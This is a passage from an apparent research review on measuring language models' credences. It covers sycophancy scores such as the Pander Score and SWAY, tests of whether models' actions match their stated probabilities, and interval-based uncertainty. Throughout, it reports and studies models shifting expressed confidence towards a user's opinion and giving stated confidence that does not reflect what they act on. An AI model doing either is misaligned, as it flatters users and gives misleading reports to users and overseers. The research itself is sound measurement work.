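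One reason for the difference may be that a temperature of 0 returns only the most likely reply. Suppose a model writes 60% with probability 0.55 and 80% with probability 0.45, and the user's opinion swaps the 0.55 and the 0.45. The single reply moves from 60% to 80%, a shift of 0.98 in log odds, while the average reply moves only from 69% to 71%, a shift of 0.10. A single reply can also miss a change, if the most likely number stays the same while others become more likely.

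The method of asking also affects whether a remedy appears to work. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers. The model's total shift fell from 1.161 to 0.776 under the one-statement method but rose from 0.505 to 0.774 under the five-statement method. Its user shift fell under both.

The user's opinion increased Phi-4's Bayesian error by 0.016 with one statement and reduced it by 0.023 with five. The paper marks neither change as significant, so this reversal may be due to chance. The evidence is better for GPT-4o-mini, whose error fell by a non-significant 0.012 with one statement and a significant 0.096 with five.

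The count out of ten produced larger errors than the single statement. In the neutral condition, the error was higher for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, rising from 0.257 to 0.512 for Phi-4 and from 0.197 to 0.420 for GPT-4o-mini. Atwell and colleagues left the method out of their main analysis. But the count question asks the model to predict its own answers rather than estimate how likely the outcome is, so a large error need not mean that its credences are incoherent. A model with a credence of 0.7 that would say "yes" every time should answer 10. The prompts also differ in the opinion conditions, where the count prompt states the evidence as known and then adds the opinion, while the other prompts mention the evidence only as someone's reason for believing.

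### Scores from chosen answers

Many studies count how often a model changes its answer instead of eliciting probabilities, but these scores also depend on the prompt. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that the two weakest forms of objection named the user's preferred answer only in the early version. When they named it in both versions, the timing effect reversed in three of five combinations of model and question format.

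They also moved the instruction on reply format from the objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave way to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare a model's one-word answers when the user leans towards an answer and when the user leans against it. Their score is

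$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans towards yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans towards no})}$$

where each probability is the share of questions that the model answers with "yes". The score needs neither a judge nor correct answers, but it depends on which answer the researcher puts in the formula. If the user's leaning raises "yes" from 3% to 6%, the score is 0.30. For the same replies, the score for "no" is 0.01, because the share of "no" only rises from 94% to 97%.

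### Reading the credence that a reply expresses

A model can also lean towards the user without changing its answer. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but says "there is still hope" to a boss who is convinced it will succeed. The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it.

To measure such shifts, they took 349 propositions on subjects such as nutrition, history and politics, and had two models write about 32 user messages on each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Eighteen models replied. Two judge models then estimated the credence $v$ that each message expressed and the credence $c$ that each reply expressed. For each proposition, the researchers fitted the line

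$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ times 100. With a score of 20, raising the user's apparent credence from 0.20 to 0.80 would raise the credence expressed in the reply from, for example, 0.30 to 0.43. The researchers removed messages that contained new evidence, so they assume that the user's opinion alone should change the reply's credence very little.

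Each judge must report the credence that a reasonable reader would attribute to the reply's author, without using its own knowledge of the subject. To fix the scale, it imagines a sincere, risk-neutral person giving this reply and estimates what that person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true. The instructions mention tone, hedges, unstated assumptions and "notable omissions", meaning caveats that a sincere person with a different credence would have added. The researchers average the two judges' scores and discard replies on which they differ by more than 0.2.

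Several checks support the judges' readings. The median reading fell in the intended range in 96.5% of runs on propositions chosen to be clearly true, clearly false or in between. When the judges scored the same replies for a proposition and for its negation, the sum of the two readings differed from 1 by only 0.029 on average. The readings correlated at 0.77 with the median human rating, although many of the human raters seem to have skimmed the text.

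The table gives scores for seven flagship models. In conversational messages, the user usually wants an answer, while in instructional messages, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. The researchers kept only messages where it clearly mattered whether the claim was true.

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
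| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Claude Fable 5's conversational score was about zero partly because its scores of +17 on moral claims and −8 on contested social science offset each other in the average.

The order of the models is more reliable than the size of their scores. Replacing the judges with a third model did not reverse any significant difference between two models. But each model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on messages written by Gemini 3 Flash, so a score near zero may be positive on one set of messages and negative on the other.

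The judge also sees the user's message, so a confident message could affect how it reads the reply. Researchers could test for this by pairing the same reply with different messages. The slightly negative scores of two older Claude models suggest that any effect is small, unless those models actually shift their answers away from the user's view.

### Omission, tone and tact

A judge can detect forms of sycophancy that don't show up in a probability alone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an uncomfortable caveat, hinting at agreement through "balanced" framing, and matching the user's level of certainty. For example, a model could give two users the same 30% probability but explain the risks to only one.

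A model can express more confidence in numbers than in prose. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it gave a number.

However, the judge may mistake politeness for credence. People soften bad news, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the example of doctors who say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. *Tactful or doubtful?* reports that listeners allow for this, taking "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition is more severe because they are more likely to hear the word as tact. The word is also vague, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which it stood for anything from 17% to 89%.

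The judge in the Pander Score cannot make the same allowance, because it is instructed to assume a sincere speaker with no strategic reason to misrepresent a belief. If a model softens its disagreement with everyone, its replies will sound more favourable to a claim when the user believes it than when the user doubts it, and the score will be positive even if the model's credence never changes.

Asking for a number may not remove tact completely. In *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, Sirota and Juanchich argue that people can interpret even numerical probabilities as attempts to be tactful.

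Shapira and colleagues found some evidence that tact is not the main cause of sycophancy. When they told models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false belief influenced the models about as much as when the user would see it. But the answers were multiple-choice, which left the models little room to soften their tone.

### A stated 0.30 that reads as 0.55

Suppose a model states a 30% chance that a deal will close, both when asked neutrally and after the user writes "I'm sure this will close". Its ordinary reply to that user mentions the obstacles briefly, praises the user's relationship with the client and adds that such deals often close late. A judge estimates that this reply conveys a 55% chance. The total shift in stated probability is zero, so the model isn't sycophantic by BASIL's first measure.

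The 0.55 matters more to the user, who normally sees only the prose. If the user will turn down another offer whenever the deal seems more likely than not to close, the reply will lead them to turn it down, which is the wrong decision given the model's own stated estimate.

A test of Bayesian updating should use the 0.30 if the prior and the likelihoods are also stated numbers. Combining a stated prior of 0.30 with a judge's posterior of 0.55 would suggest that the model treated the user's confidence as evidence 2.9 times as likely if the deal closes as if it doesn't. The model may have made no such update. A researcher could use judge-extracted credences instead, but the judge would then also have to extract the prior and likelihoods from prose, using the same scale throughout.

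The whole gap between 0.30 and 0.55 reflects sycophancy only if the judge reads the model's reply to a neutral user as 0.30. If the judge reads that reply as 0.50, the user's opinion accounts for only 0.05 of the gap, and the rest comes from how the model writes or how the judge reads.

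## Which readings predict what the model does

Suppose a company lets the model from the last example decide whether to keep negotiating or take another offer. Researchers can then check both readings against its choice. If the model acts as an agent with a credence of 0.30 would, that supports the stated number over the judge's 0.55.

### What a choice should not add to a report

Yamin and colleagues built a test on this idea that does not require knowing what the model wants. They give a model evidence about a patient and ask for the probability $p$ of a disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same evidence and ask for an action $a$. Let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If $p$ is the belief behind the choice, then anyone who knows $p$ should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the action:

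$$a \perp \theta \mid p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

This is because the evidence can affect the choice only through the belief. Two patients with the same $p$ have the same chance of each action, so any difference in how the model treats them is random and unrelated to which of them is ill. This holds even for agents that choose partly at random or dislike risk, as long as what they value depends only on the action and the outcome.

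In an invented violation, a model reports 0.30 for each of 100 patients and then diagnoses some of them with the disease.

| Action | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Diagnoses no disease | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the model's choices separate the ill from the healthy far better than its reports do. Predicting 0.30 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21, while predicting 0.60 or 0.10 depending on the model's action gives 0.15, which is 29% lower. The test measures whether the report contains the information the model acts on, not whether the report is accurate, so the model would have passed if half the people in each action group had been ill, even though 0.30 would have been badly wrong.

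Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The table gives averages over the tasks. The last two columns show how much the model's answers varied when the researchers repeated the prompt, and how much the answers changed when they told the model it would be scored by squared error.

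| Model | Fall in prediction error when the action is added | Spread of repeated answers | Change under squared-error prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

A measure of statistical dependence between action and illness, given the report, was above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the reports did not remove the dependence. However, adding the action to the report reliably improved predictions in only 8 combinations, including all four for heart disease.

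Some of the reduction in prediction error could come from noise in the replies. If a model's credence is 0.40 but a single reply is 0.30, the action will reflect the 0.40 and so add information. By a rough calculation, if single replies have a spread of 0.10, adding the action could lower the error by a few per cent. That would account for much of the average reduction for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but not for Llama's 15%, since Llama's replies were no noisier.

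The squared-error score is proper, but the models received no reward, so announcing the score tested only whether the wording of the announcement would change their reports. For three of the four models, the announcement changed the reports no more than repeating the ordinary prompt did. Llama's reports moved by more than twice their usual spread.

Yamin and colleagues add a second condition, which is that as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six the results were consistent with no shift. In the remaining combination, which tested Llama on fever, the model violated the condition.

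If a model's reports and choices meet both conditions, they could have come from a nearly rational agent that believed its reports. This doesn't show that the model believes them. An agent that picks its reports and actions at random meets the independence condition, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both. The test also can't check the scale of the reports. A model that always reports half its credence passes whenever one that reports its full credence would, because halving the numbers doesn't change which patients share a number or how they are ranked. Passing therefore doesn't show that a stated 0.40 means a credence of 0.40, which has to be known before judging the model overconfident.

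Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily give coherent probabilities. If 40% of a group of patients smoke, and the risk is 0.30 for smokers and 0.10 for the rest, the risk for a patient whose smoking habits are unknown should be the weighted average, 0.18. The models' answers to questions of this form typically departed from this rule much more than those of a statistical baseline.

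### One hidden number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder turn the question around. Instead of testing whether a report accounts for a choice, they infer a hidden belief $z$ from some of a model's responses to a case and use it to predict the others. They assume that the stated probability varies around $z$, and that for each yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

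where $\text{logit}(z)$ is the log odds of $z$. The model is equally likely to act or not when $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. With $\alpha_j = 1.39$ and $\beta_j = 2$, for example, this threshold is a belief of one third, and a belief of one half leads to action 80% of the time.

They estimated $z$ in two ways, from the stated probability alone and from every response except the one to be predicted. In the best models, the first estimate recovered over 90% of the second's predictive power, but in weak models it recovered much less. Giving each case a second hidden number, or replacing the equation with a more flexible curve, hardly changed the predictions.

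Twelve of the 13 decisions come in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt might instruct the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another might offer a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not, and the third might make a missed case twice as bad as a needless screening. An agent that maximises its expected score should have the same probability threshold in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models' thresholds varied with the wording and were often higher for bets.

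In the terms of measurement invariance, accurate prediction from one $z$ supports the configural level, at which the responses reflect a single construct. The main model doesn't test anything stricter, because each decision has its own slope and offset. Another version comes closer to a scalar test. It uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all three wordings and measures belief relative to the instructed threshold $\tau_j$:

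$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

Smolin and Wilder fitted this version to two wordings and predicted decisions under the third. For the most capable models, the AUROC was close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Less capable models lost much more accuracy than in the main analysis. For strong models, these three ways of posing a decision seem to measure the same construct on the same scale, though the study did not include token probabilities or a judge's scores.

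Some of the agreement would also arise between any two competent forecasters, since a 75-year-old with diabetes is plainly at higher risk of kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated chains of thought partly addresses this objection. Responses that followed the same chain generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different chains about the same case. The hidden number therefore reflects something about the particular run as well as the facts of the case.

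They also applied the independence test of Yamin and colleagues with $z$ in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the average leftover link between decision and outcome was below 5% of the outcome's base rate. This version of the test is lenient because they inferred $z$ from all 16 responses, including the decision they were testing.

### Bets and updates that contradict the reading

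In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured each model's credence both from the probability it stated and from the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F". They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

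If the market price of a ticket that pays 1 is 0.60 and the model's credence is 0.70, the model should buy. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or a quarter of its capital. Most models with this goal placed bets that were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. Under every combination of goal and reading, each model bet on the side its reading favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

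Most of the models had bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so an inability to calculate bets is probably not the whole explanation. The direction of a model's bets also hardly changed when the goal changed, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90. The bets evidently depended on something stable that the readings did not capture.

A model that acts against a reading may still be acting on a credence. Suppose its credence is 0.55, the market price is 0.60, and the method returns 0.80. The model should bet against the event, but an analyst who trusts the reading will count that bet as a contradiction. Whenever the price lies between the credence and the reading, an error in the reading's scale makes a rational bet look irrational. Readings taken from the probabilities of "T" and "F" are especially prone to this problem because right-or-wrong grading pushes those probabilities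 towards 0 and 1.

The same problem affects their test of updating. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, read the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared the new reading with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The mean squared gap was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, or typical differences of 0.24 to 0.50 in probability. For every model except GPT-4o, the readings predicted the diagnosis less well after the extra measurements than before. They took all these readings from the tokens because the models often refused to state a probability. Pal and colleagues accept that poor methods of extracting confidence may have caused some of the inconsistencies.

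Their third experiment shows how much the choice of method can matter. After a model answered a question, the researchers told it the answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A score of +1 means models kept their answers more often the more confident they were, and −1 means the reverse. The table compares confidence read from repeated sampling with confidence read from tokens.

| Model | SimpleQA, sampling | SimpleQA, tokens | Average of four sets, sampling | Average of four sets, tokens |
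|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | −0.891 | 0.585 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.297 | 0.224 | 0.573 | 0.761 |
| Mistral Small | 0.243 | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.421 |

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, whether Llama tended to defend or abandon its confident answers depended on the method used to measure its confidence. On average over the four question sets, Mistral was the most consistent of the three models when confidence was measured by sampling, and Gemma was the most consistent when it was measured from token probabilities. The score records only the direction of the relationship between confidence and behaviour, not its size, so a small difference in behaviour can produce a large score. Even so, a claim that Llama's behaviour contradicts its confidence needs to specify how that confidence was measured.

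Predicting what a model does may take more than one reading. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other, in all four models. Stated confidence added this information even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who keeps only the reading that best predicts accuracy may therefore lose information that helps predict the model's behavior.

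### Penalties that do not change the decision

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain under different penalties. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored 0. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its credence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is 0.50 when the penalty is 1 point, 0.91 when it is 10, and 0.99 when it is 100.

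Raising the penalty across this range hardly changed how often models abstained. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The table shows results for five of the ten models on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

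| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score from own decisions | Score from applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

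The last column shows the scores if a program had decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that the models' stated confidence is useful but the models don't act on it. But every score in that column is still below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Most of the gain may come from answering fewer questions, and any cautious rule would raise scores that way on questions this hard.

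An overconfident model can also score high on the share of decisions that fit its stated confidence. A model that always answered and always stated 99.5% would score 100%, however often it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of the ten models, although its calibration error was 0.726.

The experiment shows that stated confidence combined with the announced penalties predicts these models' decisions poorly, but it is less clear that the stated confidence is at fault. A model that developers have graded for years on right answers may answer by default, and a penalty announced in a prompt has no consequences for it. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide, the decisions hardly changed. They add that a model's decisions might fit an internal probability better than its stated one. The small models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues made the opposite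 mistake and often declined to answer after stating high confidence, so no single correction would make stated confidence predict whether a model will answer.

### Training a model to act on its own number

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model's decision can differ from what its earlier reported probability implies. The model's belief may change when it learns what is at stake, or its action may not follow from its belief.

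In one study, researchers described 200 cases from 20 public datasets in prose. They first asked for each probability five times, without mentioning payoffs, and averaged the answers. Then they presented the same evidence with costs attached and asked for a probability and an action together. For example, a model reads about a student who passed none of the first year's courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/(100 + 1,000), or 0.091. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs and in eight wordings, including ones that framed the choice as insurance, trading or betting.

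The six models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The probability also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 once the costs appeared, after allowing for sampling noise. An analyst who compared the decisions only with the earlier probabilities could not have separated these two failures.

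Reasoning before answering cut the contradiction rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, although it did not stop beliefs from shifting in general. Most contradictions in those models therefore came from not working out the consequences, so they are weak evidence that the stated probability was meaningless.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat its own original probability and choose the action it implied, without using the true outcomes. After training with worked reasoning, three models contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of items in familiar wordings. Training on short answers reduced the shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. On items with new kinds of wording, models trained on short answers still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time, and three models trained on reasoning did worse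 than their untrained versions did with reasoning.

Such training makes a model's report more useful for predicting its decisions, but it also makes those decisions a weaker test of the report. Agreement between the two is some evidence, before training, that both draw on one internal state, but afterward they may agree because the model has learned to write a number and then act on it, whatever its credence was beforehand. The agreement still shows what the model will do on prompts worded like those it trained on.

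### Intervals in place of a single number

All the tests so far measure the model's uncertainty as a single number. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the failures may come from this restriction. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, an agent's uncertainty is a range. An agent that knows a coin is fair has a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads, while one that knows nothing about two football teams may have a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for either to win. Both agents would say 0.5 if asked for one number, although only the first knows that the two outcomes are equally likely.

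They prompt the model for the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible probability of each answer. They summarise the imprecision over a set of answers by an upper bound, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. This bound is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0 for the coin and 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the match.

In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from examples, some of which had letters randomly put in lower case. More random lower case made several answers equally acceptable, and the model's ordinary stated confidence then showed more uncertainty, but its imprecision score barely changed. When the model was given more examples, its errors and its imprecision score both fell, but its ordinary stated confidence did not reflect the improvement. Ordinary stated confidence therefore seems to respond to the number of acceptable answers, and the imprecision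 score to the model's errors.

On real questions, the benefit depended on the model. For GPT-5, the intervals separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as ordinary stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.859 respectively on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the intervals did better, at 0.786 against 0.733.

Yang and colleagues also compared four rules for predicting which answer a model would choose on ambiguous questions, and the maximin rule matched the models' choices most often. This rule picks the answer with the highest lower probability, while the maximax rule picks the one with the highest upper probability. If answer A has a probability range of 0.40 to 0.50 and answer B has a range of 0.20 to 0.70, maximin picks A and maximax picks B. The other two rules used single probabilities, either directly or averaged over possible meanings of the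 question.

If a model's state is a range of probabilities, a stated 0.30 and a judge's 0.55 may both be acceptable summaries of it, and there is no fact about which is the credence. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 would also explain why an agent might refuse both to buy and to sell a ticket at 0.5. A researcher who forces such an agent to choose a side will learn little about its beliefs.

Detecting a range of probabilities takes bets on both sides of a question, and Smolin and Wilder's bets were all on the same side. An agent that accepts a bet only when its lower probability is high enough would behave, in every one of those bets, as if the lower probability were its belief. Their finding that a second hidden number did not improve their predictions is therefore not evidence against a range.

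The case for ranges is still weak. Both ends of a range are stated numbers, so each may be offset or noisy, and a model could write "0.3 to 0.7" because people often do. Yang and colleagues assume that stated uncertainty is approximately rational and say they cannot fully verify this.

### Choices as another fallible reading

Refusing to bet on either side does not prove that an agent has a range of credences, because an agent with a precise credence may simply dislike risk. The same difficulty arises whenever a researcher infers a belief from a choice. If a model puts a patient's risk at 10% and recommends screening, it may believe that number and consider a missed case at least nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. The choice would also fit a credence of 40% and a view that a missed case is only one and a half times as bad, in which case the stated 10% would be wrong.

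Choices also depend on wording and on the model's competence, as the effects of framing and reasoning show, and in optimisation tasks a model may choose an option merely to explore it. In most of these studies, the "action" is a line such as "Choice: A" in reply to a hypothetical question, so it is itself an elicited response. When it conflicts with a stated probability, the conflict alone does not show which of the two misrepresents the model's credence.

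Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by measuring the model's preferences first. They could offer it bets on an urn whose contents the prompt describes and find the probability at which it switches from declining to accepting. They could then use that threshold to interpret its bets on questions where the right credence is unknown, such as who will win an election. Pal and colleagues' check with a fair coin was a simple version. The method assumes that the model weighs gains and losses the same way in both kinds of bet, which researchers would also have to test.

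If the only goal is to predict an agent's behaviour, the conditions of measurement matter more than the credence. The small models' stated probabilities moved by around 0.2 when the models were told the costs. A probability elicited without costs may therefore poorly predict what such a model will do once it knows them, even if it is the better estimate of the risk.
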